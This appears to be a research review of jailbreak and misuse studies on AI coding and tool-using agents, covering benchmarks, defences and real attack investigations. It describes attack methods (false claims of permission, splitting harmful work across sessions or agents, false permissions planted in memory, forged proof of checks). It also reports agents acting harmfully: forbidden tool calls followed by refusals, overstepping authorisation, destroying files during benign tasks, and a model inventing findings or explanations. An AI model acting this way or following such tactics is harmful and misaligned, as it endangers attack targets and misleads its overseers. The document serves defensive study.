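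Some evidence suggests that refusals can fail even without a long series of steps. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched requests, first in plain chat and then with tools available. The setup had no planning or memory. A tool call is a structured instruction to connected software, such as an order to transfer money. Of the harmful requests a model had refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call. The lowest figure is not very reassuring, because Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe.

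The tool versions of the requests also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. To look for a cause, Gupta and colleagues measured an internal signal associated with refusal. The signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. This worked mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all, so the signal explains only part of the failure.

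A model can also act first and refuse afterwards. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six commercial and open models with mock tools that returned sensitive data. Under an ordinary system prompt, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden tool call and then refused in its final message in 21% of jailbreak attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 2%. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals came with a forbidden tool call, and a judge who read only the final messages would have wrongly recorded those 211 as safe.

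### Telling the agent to check first

Saha and colleagues tested a simple defence on the multi-file projects with five models. They added an instruction to the system prompt telling the agent to examine the request and the folder before doing anything, and to refuse if finishing the task could cause harm. Compliance fell by between 19 and 43 percentage points for four of the models, most for Mistral Large, and hardly changed for Qwen3-235B.

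This is a better result than Zhou and colleagues got from a safety instruction, which had little effect on most of their models. The reason may be that in JAWS-Bench the evidence is already in the folder when the agent starts, while in a *MoCHA* conversation it appears piece by piece. Cartagena and Teixeira also found that a safety instruction helped. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs without it and 73% with it, and the other five models improved too.

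Saha and colleagues tested the defence only on malicious projects, so an agent that refused every task would have had a perfect score. A fair trial would include ordinary projects and legitimate security tools, which can look a lot like malware. Even with the instruction, Mistral Large complied on about a third of the malicious projects.

### A clean exit and a harmful effect

Running the code is a stricter test than reading it, but a program that finishes without an error hasn't necessarily done any harm. It may print a help message and stop, or skip its harmful part because the container has no suitable target. Spyware meant to run until someone stops it may never exit cleanly, and a test that requires a clean exit would then wrongly count it as a failure.

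The judging agent is told to try running the program, but it may also simulate or describe the steps, so some verdicts may rest only on reading the code. The manual check of 50 verdicts makes large errors unlikely. It would still be more convincing to check the container for a specific harmful effect, such as a change to a file that the program should not have touched.

JAWS-Bench also can't show whether extra turns help an attacker, because its three conditions vary the files, not the user's messages. The attacker never replies to a refusal or changes approach. The agent ran each request once, so the results don't show how much a second or third attempt would raise the attacker's success rate.

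The choice of agent software made only a modest difference. Most of the tests used OpenHands, an open-source agent. Saha and colleagues repeated the empty-folder test with SWE-Agent and OpenAI's Codex agent, and the attack success rate was between 28% and 32% for all three. The Codex run used a different model from the other two, so its result isn't directly comparable with theirs.

All seven models in the main tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so the exact rates are now mainly useful for comparing conditions within the study.

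### Harm from harmless requests

Agents can also cause harm that the user didn't ask for while completing a harmless task. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this "harmful success" in *VeriHarm-Bench*. In one of their examples, the user wants a script that merges one file into another and can safely run more than once. The agent merges the files correctly, then empties the source file so that a repeat run has nothing left to add.

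Each of the 150 tasks has two hidden tests that run after the agent finishes. One checks the work, and the other checks for a specific harm, such as a deleted file or permissions that are too broad. The benchmark therefore measures actual effects, which JAWS-Bench doesn't do. The table shows the results for four leading models of 2026.

| Model | Task completed | Completed with harm | Completed safely |
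| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

Chen and colleagues searched for tasks that lead agents to cause harm, so these rates don't describe everyday use. They started from 200 ordinary shell tasks and used two language models to reword the requests slightly, by leaving out a detail or giving the agent more freedom. They kept a reworded task if a weaker agent completed it and caused harm. Otherwise, the language model could try again, up to five attempts in all. This produced 1,046 candidates. The same two models then scored them for quality, and the 150 with the highest average scores became the benchmark.

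Figures from the search give a rough idea of how much this selection matters. Only 16% to 21% of attempts on the first rewording ended in harmful success, depending on which model did the rewording. The agents in the search were weaker than the four in the table, and the first rewording was already meant to cause harm.

Some of the tasks are also flawed. Three people reviewed a sample of 25 and judged 21 valid, meaning the request was realistic, the harm was outside what the user wanted and the test detected it correctly. If the same share of all 150 tasks is valid, about 24 are not. Even if all 24 had counted as harmful, about half of the valid tasks would still have ended in harm. But each task's test checks for only one kind of harm, and only in the final state of the container, so it misses some damage.

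Other tests with less selection found lower rates. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four agent products on 500 harmless scenarios and counted the runs in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. The rate was between 0.2% and 27.7%, depending on the product and the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% in one product to 27.7% in another. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had the lowest rates. Saha and colleagues ran OpenHands in a mode that never waits for a person, which switched off what may be its most useful safeguard.

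The wording of the test had a large effect here too. On a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the request spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of them without that passage. *SNARE* (2026) reports an overstepping rate of 19.5% over 10,000 harmless runs, but its method used more of the runs on the scenarios that most often led to overstepping.

### The baseline a jailbreak test needs

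If agents sometimes delete files or expose data when nobody is attacking them, a jailbreak test can't blame the attack for all the harm it finds. What the attack contributes is

added harm = harm rate with the attack − harm rate on the same task without it

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) show in *SABER* how large the second term can be. They tested 13 models on 716 tasks in realistic project folders and excluded runs in which the agent was incapable. When the folder contained an attacker's hidden instructions, 70.1% of runs involved a harmful action. When both the request and the folder were innocent, 68.3% did. Claude Opus 4.6, the safest model overall, did harm more often without an attacker (60.2%) than with one (43.7%).

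The two conditions used different tasks, so the 1.8-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the attack. But anyone who saw only the 70.1% would probably have attributed most of it to the attacker. Running the same task with and without the attack would avoid this mistake. Hidden instructions are also a form of indirect prompt injection, not a jailbreak.

The right baseline depends on what the test counts. In JAWS-Bench, the harm is the malicious program itself, which an agent is unlikely to write unless someone asks for it, so the baseline for its attack success rate is probably close to zero. The rate at which the code runs should instead be compared with the rate on similar harmless projects. If GPT-4.1 could fill a similar gap in a harmless project and get it running 45% of the time, its 44% on malicious projects would mean that safety training had hardly slowed the attacker down.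 If it managed 90% on harmless projects, something about the malicious ones, perhaps a partial reluctance to help, would be halving its performance.

The baseline also affects the choice of defence. An instruction to refuse harmful tasks can stop some jailbreaks, but it doesn't help the user who asked the agent to merge two files, because the agent should carry out that request without emptying the second file.

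## Harmful tasks spread over several requests to agents with tools

In JAWS-Bench, the attacker sends one message and the agent then works on its own. An attacker could instead spread a harmful task over several requests. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps by giving six agents the same 365 harmful tasks, once as a single request and once as a conversation. On average, the agents carried out 55% of the tasks as single requests and 71% as conversations. The extra turns may not have caused the rise, because the conversations also worded the harm less openly, and two other studies from 2026 found that extra turns rarely helped.

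### The same tasks in one request and in several

The test set, MT-AgentRisk, covers five kinds of tool: a file system, a command line, a database, a web browser and the note-taking service Notion. Most of the tasks come from earlier test sets of single requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each task as a conversation of two to seven turns, 3.19 on average, and the team checked by hand that every conversation still led to the same harm. The agents used the actual tools inside OpenHands. GPT-4.1 classified each run, based on its record, as completed, refused or failed for technical reasons. The table gives the percentages of tasks completed and refused.

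| Model | Success, one request | Success, several turns | Refusal, one request | Refusal, several turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7 | 71.8 | 43.6 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 55.1 | 78.1 | 34.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5 | 39.7 | 66.3 | 50.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.5 | 78.9 | 22.7 | 6.0 |
| Seed 1.6 | 63.3 | 73.2 | 21.9 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 76.2 | 84.9 | 7.1 | 1.1 |
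| Average | 55.0 | 71.1 | 32.6 | 15.0 |

Success rose by 16 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 8.8 points for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 27.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Refusals fell by about as much. The agents refused less than half as often in conversations as on single requests, even though a refusal at any turn counted, which gave them more chances to refuse. DeepSeek refused only 7% of the single requests, so its refusals could not fall much, and its small rise in success is not a sign of robustness.

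The rise in success also depended on the kind of tool, averaging 29 points over the six models for command-line tasks but only 8 for browser tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that commands are easy to chain together, which makes their purpose easier to hide. They also quote success rates of 51% for GPT-5.2 and 88.6% for DeepSeek in conversations, but these cover only the file-system tasks.

Human reviewers checked 309 runs that the judge, GPT-4.1, had marked as completed, and agreed with 94% of these verdicts. They did not review runs marked as refused or failed, so they could find false successes but not successes that GPT-4.1 had missed.

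### Turns or wording

The harm is explicit in the single requests. Rewriting them as conversations spread the harm over several messages and was also meant to make every message look ordinary. An agent might comply more often because the harm is introduced gradually, or just because it is not explicit in any message.

About 70% of the conversations kept the harmful task in one piece but made it less visible, while the other 30% divided it into parts. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two kinds succeeded about equally often (73.2% and 69.4%, a difference within the margin of error), so dividing the task gave no clear advantage. This suggests that concealing the harmful aim, which an attacker can also do in a single message, accounted for much of the attacks' success. Putting each conversation's messages into one request would test this directly.

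Li and colleagues ran a control on 70 tasks, inserting simple, unrelated requests between the existing turns and leaving the harmful messages unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed more of the harmful tasks as the conversations got longer, which is good evidence that length itself has some effect, at least on this model. But the control started from conversations that already concealed the harm, so it doesn't show how much of the original rise in success, when one request became about three turns, was due to the number of turns. Success rose further, from 14.3% to 58.6% at ten turns, when a language model spread the harmful task itself over more turns, but that changed the wording again.

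Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the conversations and also had the largest rise in success, possibly because a model is unusually willing to follow requests written in its own style. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the conversations for 100 of the tasks, success still rose for every agent, though slightly less, so this effect can't explain the main result.

Human attackers did better than either model. Four experienced red teamers each turned 25 tasks into conversations, told only to spread the attack over several turns in whatever way would work best. Success against Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 39% to 93%. They could also choose their own wording, so the cause of the increase is just as uncertain. Still, the automatic conversations clearly understate what a skilled person can do.

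*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the effect of multiple turns from the effect of wording. Its automated attacker leads an agent through a series of actions that each look harmless and cause harm only in combination. The attack succeeded in 91.2% of 483 cases, averaged over eight agents. On 390 of those cases, a single request with the same final goal succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full conversation.

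The team concludes that spreading the intent over several steps is critical for getting past safety mechanisms, but its own figures suggest that the earlier turns helped the agent finish the task more than they made it less likely to refuse. A judge model rated at most 1% of the requests as harmful in either version, and the agent refused 0.5% of the time in both. The conversations also allowed up to three attempts at the final step, and the second and third attempts added six percentage points to the success rate against GPT-4.1 on the full set of cases.

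The STAC attacker had advantages that a real attacker would often lack. It could see the data behind the tools, and the agent received the earlier turns as a ready-made history, as if it had already cooperated. On 32 tasks with live tools, where the attacker could not see the data, the attack succeeded 35.5% of the time.

### Attacks that gained little from extra turns

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) takes its attacks from a public contest with $6,500 in prizes, in which participants tried to make a payment agent send money where it shouldn't. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of these attacks in a simulated bank against 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Each attack ran once with all of the attacker's messages and once with only the last. The bank's records show where the money went, so no judge was needed.

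The most relevant results come from the settings that allowed payments to some recipients and forbade all others. When only the model stood in the way, forbidden payments went through in 10 of 39,324 runs with the last message alone and in 130 of 37,518 with the full series. That looks like a large advantage for multi-turn attacks, but nearly all of it comes from one technique:

| Technique | Last message only | All messages |
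| --- | --- | --- |
| Forged data, mostly false proof of a completed check | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
| All other techniques | 9 of 37,140 | 18 of 35,335 |

The rate for the other techniques roughly doubled, but the numbers are too small to conclude much from, especially because many successes came from the same few people. A single contest session produced 67 of the 140 forbidden payments. The successful technique also worked on only seven of the 14 models.

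Sending only the last message drops everything that came before it, whereas a true single-message version would contain the whole attack. The comparison should therefore favour the full series, which makes it more striking that most techniques gained so little. However, the replays were fixed scripts that participants had written in response to a different agent, so they may understate what extra turns offer a live attacker. Forbidden payments were also rare in both conditions, at 0.2% of runs overall, so the result may not carry over to agents with looser rules.

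In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained a small language model to attack an agent through conversation. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the attacker mainly when the agent used a tool in a way it would normally refuse. The target was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. On 41 difficult tasks kept out of training, the attacker's success rate rose from 1.7% before training to 67.0% after.

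A test of whether the number of turns mattered compared two trained attackers. One could send up to three messages, and the other could send only one, with a larger length limit. The multi-turn attacker's success rate peaked at 77.4%, and the single-turn attacker's peaked at 73.1%. Both came to rely on one short message phrased like an instruction, and neither learned to persuade gradually.

A four-point difference between two peaks on 41 tasks is too small to show that either attacker was better. Three turns also leave little room for the slow escalation that Crescendo uses. The result may be specific to the target, too. The single-turn attacker succeeded 58% of the time against DeepSeek V3.1 but at most 1% against Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku. If one message can exploit a model's weakness, the attacker need not learn a longer attack, but a target without that weakness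 might require a different approach.

Most of these results fit the explanation that extra turns help mainly when an earlier message sets up something a later one relies on. The false proof in the payment contest and the prepared history in STAC both did this. The control with unrelated requests is the exception, because success rose even though those requests set up nothing. Length probably has a separate effect, but the evidence here comes from one model and 70 tasks.

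### Teaching an agent how its tools can cause harm

Li, Yu and colleagues also developed a defence, ToolShield, that prepares an agent before it meets an attacker. When the agent gets a new tool, it reads the documentation and works out how each function could cause harm. It then writes test tasks, some with several turns, and runs them in an isolated environment. Finally, it turns what happened into a short list of lessons that stays in its context from then on, without changing the model's weights.

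ToolShield lowered the average success rate of the MT-AgentRisk conversations from 71% to 41%. The rate fell most for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 71.8% to 21.9%. For Gemini 3 Flash, it fell only from 78.9% to 59.7%. ToolShield also cut the success rate of single requests to Claude from 44.7% to 9.6%, so it is not specifically a defence against multi-turn attacks.

The team compared several defences on 100 of the conversations, again with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

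| Defence | Attack success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 88% |
| LlamaFirewall, which checks prompts and actions | 85% |
| General safety instructions | 42% |
| A guardrail model that reads the whole record at each step | 16% |
| ToolShield | 15% |
| The guardrail model and ToolShield together | 7% |

The guardrail model did about as well as ToolShield but cost nearly twice as much to run. Without a defence, these 100 conversations succeeded against Claude 88% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the full set. The ranking of the defences is still informative, but they would probably reduce the success rate by less on the full set.

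With ToolShield, Claude refused none of 170 harmless tasks and completed 94.1% of them, compared with 95.3% without it. A refusal rate above about 2% is therefore unlikely for tasks of this kind. There is much less evidence about harmless tasks that resemble attacks. A language model wrote ten harmless tasks that might trigger an overbroad lesson. Claude completed all of them, but with so few tasks the true refusal rate could still be as high as 25%.

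ToolShield did less well against an attacker that adapts. When the STAC team tested it on GPT-4.1, the attack's final success rate fell from 93.4% to 78.1%. With ToolShield in place, the rate was 68.5% after the first attempt at the final step, and retries raised it to 78.1%.

### Steering the next action

A model that refuses a harmful task stated plainly may accept the same task spread over several turns. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) use this difference to train a defence called ReDiR. They show the model the plainly stated task, keep its refusals, and train an add-on that makes the model refuse in the same way when it sees only the multi-turn conversation.

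Before each action, the add-on reads everything so far, including the output of tools. It compresses this into eight vectors, or lists of numbers, which the model receives along with the conversation. If *X* is the conversation and *Z* is the set of vectors, the model chooses its next action from [*X*; *Z*] instead of from *X* alone. The model's original weights stay the same. Training minimises

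*L* = *L*(safe) + 3 · *L*(keep)

where *L*(safe) is large if the model fails to reproduce the refusals, and *L*(keep) is large if the add-on changes its behaviour on harmless tasks.

The team trained ReDiR on 55 file-system tasks from MT-AgentRisk and tested it on three small open models. The table shows attack success on the 295 tasks that use other tools. MAGE, another defence, uses a separate model to keep a record of possible risks and check each action against it.

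| Model | No defence | ToolShield | MAGE | ReDiR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 51.9% | 25.4% | 6.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 26.1% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 49.2% | 33.6% | 6.8% |

ToolShield is designed to explore every new tool, but here its lessons came only from file-system tasks, which put it at a disadvantage. Even on those tasks, at least 54% of attacks still succeeded. The small size of the models may be part of the reason, since Li, Yu and colleagues found that weaker agents write less useful lessons.

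ReDiR's results are excellent, but its test conversations resemble its training conversations in everything except the tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both sets from the same designs, so ReDiR may have partly learned to recognise their style. ReDiR helped much less on AgentDojo, which tests indirect prompt injection, lowering the attack success rate on Qwen3.5-9B from 20.7% to 13.1%. Indirect prompt injection is a different kind of attack, so the weaker result doesn't prove that ReDiR depends on style. Conversations written by human red teamers would be a better test.

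ReDiR refused none of 50 harmless tasks, while MAGE wrongly refused five. With a sample this small, ReDiR's true rate of wrong refusals could still be up to about 6%. Dai and colleagues tried to weaken ReDiR by adding up to eight harmless requests before the final harmful one. The attack's success rate on 30 tasks stayed between 6.7% and 10%, so the extra requests made little difference. This test was fairly mild, because the attacker followed a fixed plan instead of searching for conversations that ReDiR handles badly.

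Adding ReDiR requires access to the model's internals, so a company could add it to an open model it runs itself but not to a commercial model it reaches over the internet.

### Measuring how a model's internal state moves

*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the model's internals, but to detect attacks. A model's internal state changes with each new message or tool result it reads. The paper's system, DART, measures how far that state has moved in a direction associated with harmful conversations.

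Let *h*₀ be the state after the system prompt and *h*ᵢ the state after *i* further pieces of context. The direction *u* comes from the average difference between how the state moves in harmful conversations and how it moves in harmless ones. After *t* pieces of context, the score is

*A*ₜ = Σ (*h*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ₋₁) · *u* = (*h*ₜ − *h*₀) · *u*

where the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *t*. The intermediate states cancel out, so the score depends only on the total movement since the start. Several small movements can therefore raise an alarm even if none of them would do so alone. When the score passes a threshold, DART adds a reminder to the context that points to the message responsible for the largest movement and tells the agent not to continue.

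Ordinary conversations also make the state drift, and over a long conversation this drift can hide an attack. The team therefore removes the main directions of this harmless drift from *u*. The correction matters most on ASEval, a test set that hides instructions in otherwise harmless runs. It raised detection there from 7–40%, depending on the model, to 60–85%.

The table gives results for six open models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters.

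| | MT-AgentRisk | ASEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks detected | 100% | 60–85% |
| False alarms on harmless conversations | 12% on average (0–28%) | 0% |
| Attack success, without and with DART | 84% → 25% | 97% → 52% |
| Harmless conversations without a refusal | 93% → 85% | 97% → 97% |

"Attack success" is defined loosely here, as any harmful conversation in which the agent's final reply isn't a refusal. This includes cases where the agent tried to do harm and failed, and leaves out cases where it did the harm and then refused, as GPT-5.2 sometimes did in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests. The rates therefore can't be compared with those for ReDiR, but they can be compared with the team's own test of ToolShield, which lowered success from 84% to 55% and left 91% of harmless conversations without a refusal. DART stopped more attacks than ToolShield but also refused in more harmless conversations.

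If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, a false-alarm rate of 12% means about 120 false alarms for every attack. An alarm only triggers a reminder, so the agent often carries on with the harmless task. Even so, an eight-point loss means the agent would refuse about 80 harmless users for each attacker.

DART's reminder is less reliable than its detector. The detector raised an alarm for every MT-AgentRisk attack, yet a quarter still succeeded, including about half of those on Qwen3-32B. In a small test with a stricter threshold, Wang and colleagues had DART stop the agent instead of reminding it, and no attack succeeded. Reminders can also make attacks more likely to succeed. In tests with hidden instructions, the reminder quoted the suspicious text, and some small models followed the quoted instructions. On one set of attacks meant to steal data, this raised the success rate against Qwen3-8B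 from 33% to 87%.

It is also unclear whether the detector recognises harmful purpose or just style. It separated harmful from harmless MT-AgentRisk conversations almost perfectly even before the correction for drift, possibly because the two groups also differ in style. In a separate experiment on hidden instructions, the team tested a detector trained on a different kind of attack. It flagged 100% of malicious instructions, but also 98% of harmless ones in the same packaging. This result may not apply to multi-turn conversations, but it shows that a detector of this type can respond mostly to form. A better test would use harmless conversations with nearly the same steps as an attack, such as an administrator deleting old accounts.

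### When a fixed rule is enough

Some harmful actions are recognisable without the rest of the conversation. Uchibeke also tested a program that checks each payment against a list of permitted recipients before any money moves. In 68,970 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the program was present, forbidden payments fell from 105 to zero. The program still approved more than 99% of the payments that the models requested. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the program, but has published the data and the code for the analysis. All the requests came from attackers, so the experiment doesn't show how often the program would block a legitimate customer.

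The check works because a payment to the wrong recipient breaks a rule by itself, whatever the attacker said earlier. Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec, which also checks actions against fixed rules, on MT-AgentRisk conversations. It never intervened, because its rules permitted each action individually and the harm came from the combination.

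## What misuse investigations and developers' own tests show

Criminals and spies have used AI coding agents in real attacks. They got past refusals by claiming to have permission and by splitting the work into pieces, which are simpler methods than most of the experiments used. Investigations of these cases don't show how often such methods work. Developers can measure how often attacks work on their own models, but their recent results are mixed, and they decide what to publish.

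### What attackers typed

The most direct evidence is in *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an investigation that the security research group Cisco Talos published in August 2026. Talos collected records of what attackers had typed into coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had accidentally exposed these records online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

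Talos found that attackers often just claimed to own the systems they were targeting, and the models didn't require proof. It found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Other attackers said they were working on a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find security flaws, or taking part in a hacking competition. Some split risky work across several sessions and files. Some wrote a claim of permission into the agent's memory so that it applied to every later session.

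In the logs, models complied after these claims, but some might have complied without them. Campbell and colleagues found that mentioning authorisation made 2024 models refuse more often. Those models still answered most such requests, and an attacker can try again after a refusal. Sending current coding agents the same requests with and without a claim of ownership would show whether the claim makes them more likely to comply.

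Agents that complied didn't always succeed, either. One operator, who may have been doing partly legitimate security work, had an agent run more than 500 commands over 64 sessions. The agent tried about 1.9 million passwords on one site without getting in.

### Objections that came too late

One attacker with little programming knowledge asked a model for a tool to flood servers with traffic, supposedly to test their own defences. The model built it after the attacker answered questions about the targets. Once later messages made the real purpose clearer, the model kept objecting, but by then the attacker had a basic working version and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs that could send the traffic.

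The model objected only after doing much of the work, as in some *MoCHA* conversations. Its late objections still had some value, because the attacker couldn't fix the tool alone and had to keep arguing with the model.

In another case, the operator of a bulk email system wanted to write to people who had never signed up for the service. The model warned that the plan resembled phishing. The operator then claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were former users. The data contradicted this claim, but the model withdrew its objection and invented an explanation for the discrepancy. This is perhaps the Talos case closest to the multi-turn jailbreaks in the experiments, although the model had only warned the operator and never firmly refused.

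Some novices who asked models to test companies' systems had less success. The models often required proof of authorisation, though sometimes an attacker only had to repeat that the work was for a bug bounty. After a model refused another attacker's request, the attacker switched to one without safeguards. The agent running on that model then copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users.

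### Splitting work across sessions

When an attacker splits a project across six separate conversations, the model usually receives only one part at a time, and so does a judge who reads one conversation.

Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and each of one user's six sessions contains a request that attackers are five times as likely as honest users to make. Based on any one of these sessions alone, the chance that the user is an attacker is only about 0.05%. If the six requests are independent evidence, they multiply the odds by 5⁶, or 15,625, and the chance rises to about 61%, which would give someone who could see all six sessions good reason to investigate.

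The clearest example in the Talos investigation is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran break-ins autonomously. It divided the work among more than a dozen agents with different roles, without giving any of them the whole aim. The operators also seem to have preferred neutral wording to hacking terms. They broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found almost no sign that the models had refused.

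Tests such as SafeMT and MT-AgentRisk can't detect this weakness, because each test case puts all the evidence in a single conversation, even when the script has eight turns. A suitable test would group sessions by simulated user, include honest users with similar work, and check whether a defence can distinguish them from malicious users.

The cross-session tracking that Brown and colleagues propose works only if the company knows which sessions belong to the same person. Attackers can open several accounts or use models from different companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who spent about three weeks using a stolen API key, a credential that lets a program access the model. A system that tracked users by their keys would have grouped the criminals' requests with the owner's.

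A false permission in an agent's memory gives the agent misleading context before the conversation starts, whereas splitting a request hides its purpose by removing context. Tests that begin with an empty memory will miss false permissions too.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which attackers split their work into smaller requests and falsely claimed to have permission. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

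The attackers built software around Claude Code that divided each operation into technical tasks that looked legitimate individually and gave them to separate Claude agents. They posed as employees of cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Their software tracked the whole operation and chose new tasks based on earlier results, so it behaved much like an adaptive attacker, with little human input.

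Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, which included finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scanning to attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

Outside researchers questioned how autonomous the attack was, according to Briefly's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*. The 90% figure depends on how one measures work. Anthropic based it on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, so by that measure software that sends several requests a second will account for most of the activity even if a few human decisions matter more. Anthropic could also see only what happened through Claude, so it had to estimate how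 much the attackers did elsewhere.

Claude did a large share of the work, but not all of it was useful. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Whatever the exact percentage, the attackers got Claude to carry out real break-ins, which it was trained to refuse, by disguising their purpose. But Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude refused, how many times the attackers had to rephrase a task, or whether the false identity would have worked if they hadn't also split the work into separate tasks.

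Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of its sustained activity. Monitoring across many requests can therefore reveal an attack even when each request looks harmless, at least if the attacker is this active. The group sent thousands of requests at its peak, and a slower attacker might have escaped notice for longer.

### The same division of labour in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic had found attackers working this way in every class it investigated, from state agencies to individuals. Publicly available software now provides much of what the espionage group had to build.

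In one of the new cases, an espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. People stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

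Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against such activity than its other models. The safeguards may be the reason, but attackers may also have found Anthropic's other models sufficient, or used Fable without Anthropic noticing.

### No documented role for images

Images don't appear to have helped the attackers get past refusals in either the 2025 campaign or the Talos cases above. An attacker who can get help by claiming to own a server has little reason to prepare an image. These cases also fit the experiments with adaptive attackers, in which text usually worked at least as well as images.

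However, Talos took its logs from coding tools, where people work mostly in text, so they would probably not include someone using images to attack an ordinary chat app. The lack of image attacks in the logs is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare, and no evidence that models resist them.

### Cases without a total

Investigators can't calculate an attack success rate because they see only detected attacks. Anthropic also says it chose its 2026 cases because they were notable rather than typical.

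Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and 100 succeed. If a company detects half of the successes, because they do visible damage, but only 5% of the failures, it will find 50 successes and 45 failures. The success rate will seem to be 53%, when it is really 10%. If instead the successes are harder to find, because the attackers made them look like ordinary work, the company might detect 5% of the successes and half of the failures. It would then find 5 successes and 450 failures, and the success rate would seem to be about 1%.

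The Talos logs have a similar problem because they come from people careless enough to expose their records, who may be less skilled than other attackers. People who gave up after the first refusal would also have left few records, which would make the models look more compliant than they are.

It can also be hard to tell whether AI contributed to a crime. Talos describes an operator who used AI throughout their servers and mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, with up to 582 connected at once. But the recovered conversations don't directly link the AI to the mining software.

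### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their models

Developers know how many attempts failed in their own tests. They publish many of the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Coverage varies even within one company. The table compares the section headings in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the update *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

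| Model | Separate section on multi-turn jailbreaks | Separate section on images | Separate section on safe responses by agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, October | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, October | No | Yes | Yes |

All three documents treat images and jailbreaks separately, and none of their headings on model safety and robustness names a test that combines images with several turns. OpenAI may still have run such a test. The Terra addendum's general section on jailbreaks, for example, could include multi-turn attacks. But a model could do well on separate image and jailbreak tests and still be vulnerable to an attacker who introduces an image halfway through a long conversation.

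GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview*. This comparison does not show how often attacks still succeed.

The improvement didn't fully carry over to the next version. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the November system card, reports that OpenAI found regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz describes the problem as only partly mitigated. Both GPT-6.2 models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capabilities, so a successful jailbreak could help an attacker a great deal. Stricter refusals could also block more requests from legitimate security researchers.

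Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but responded badly to harmful single-turn requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Multi-turn and single-turn results can therefore differ, so a developer that published only one would give an incomplete picture. Anthropic also found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but how reassuring that is depends on how hard the testers searched.

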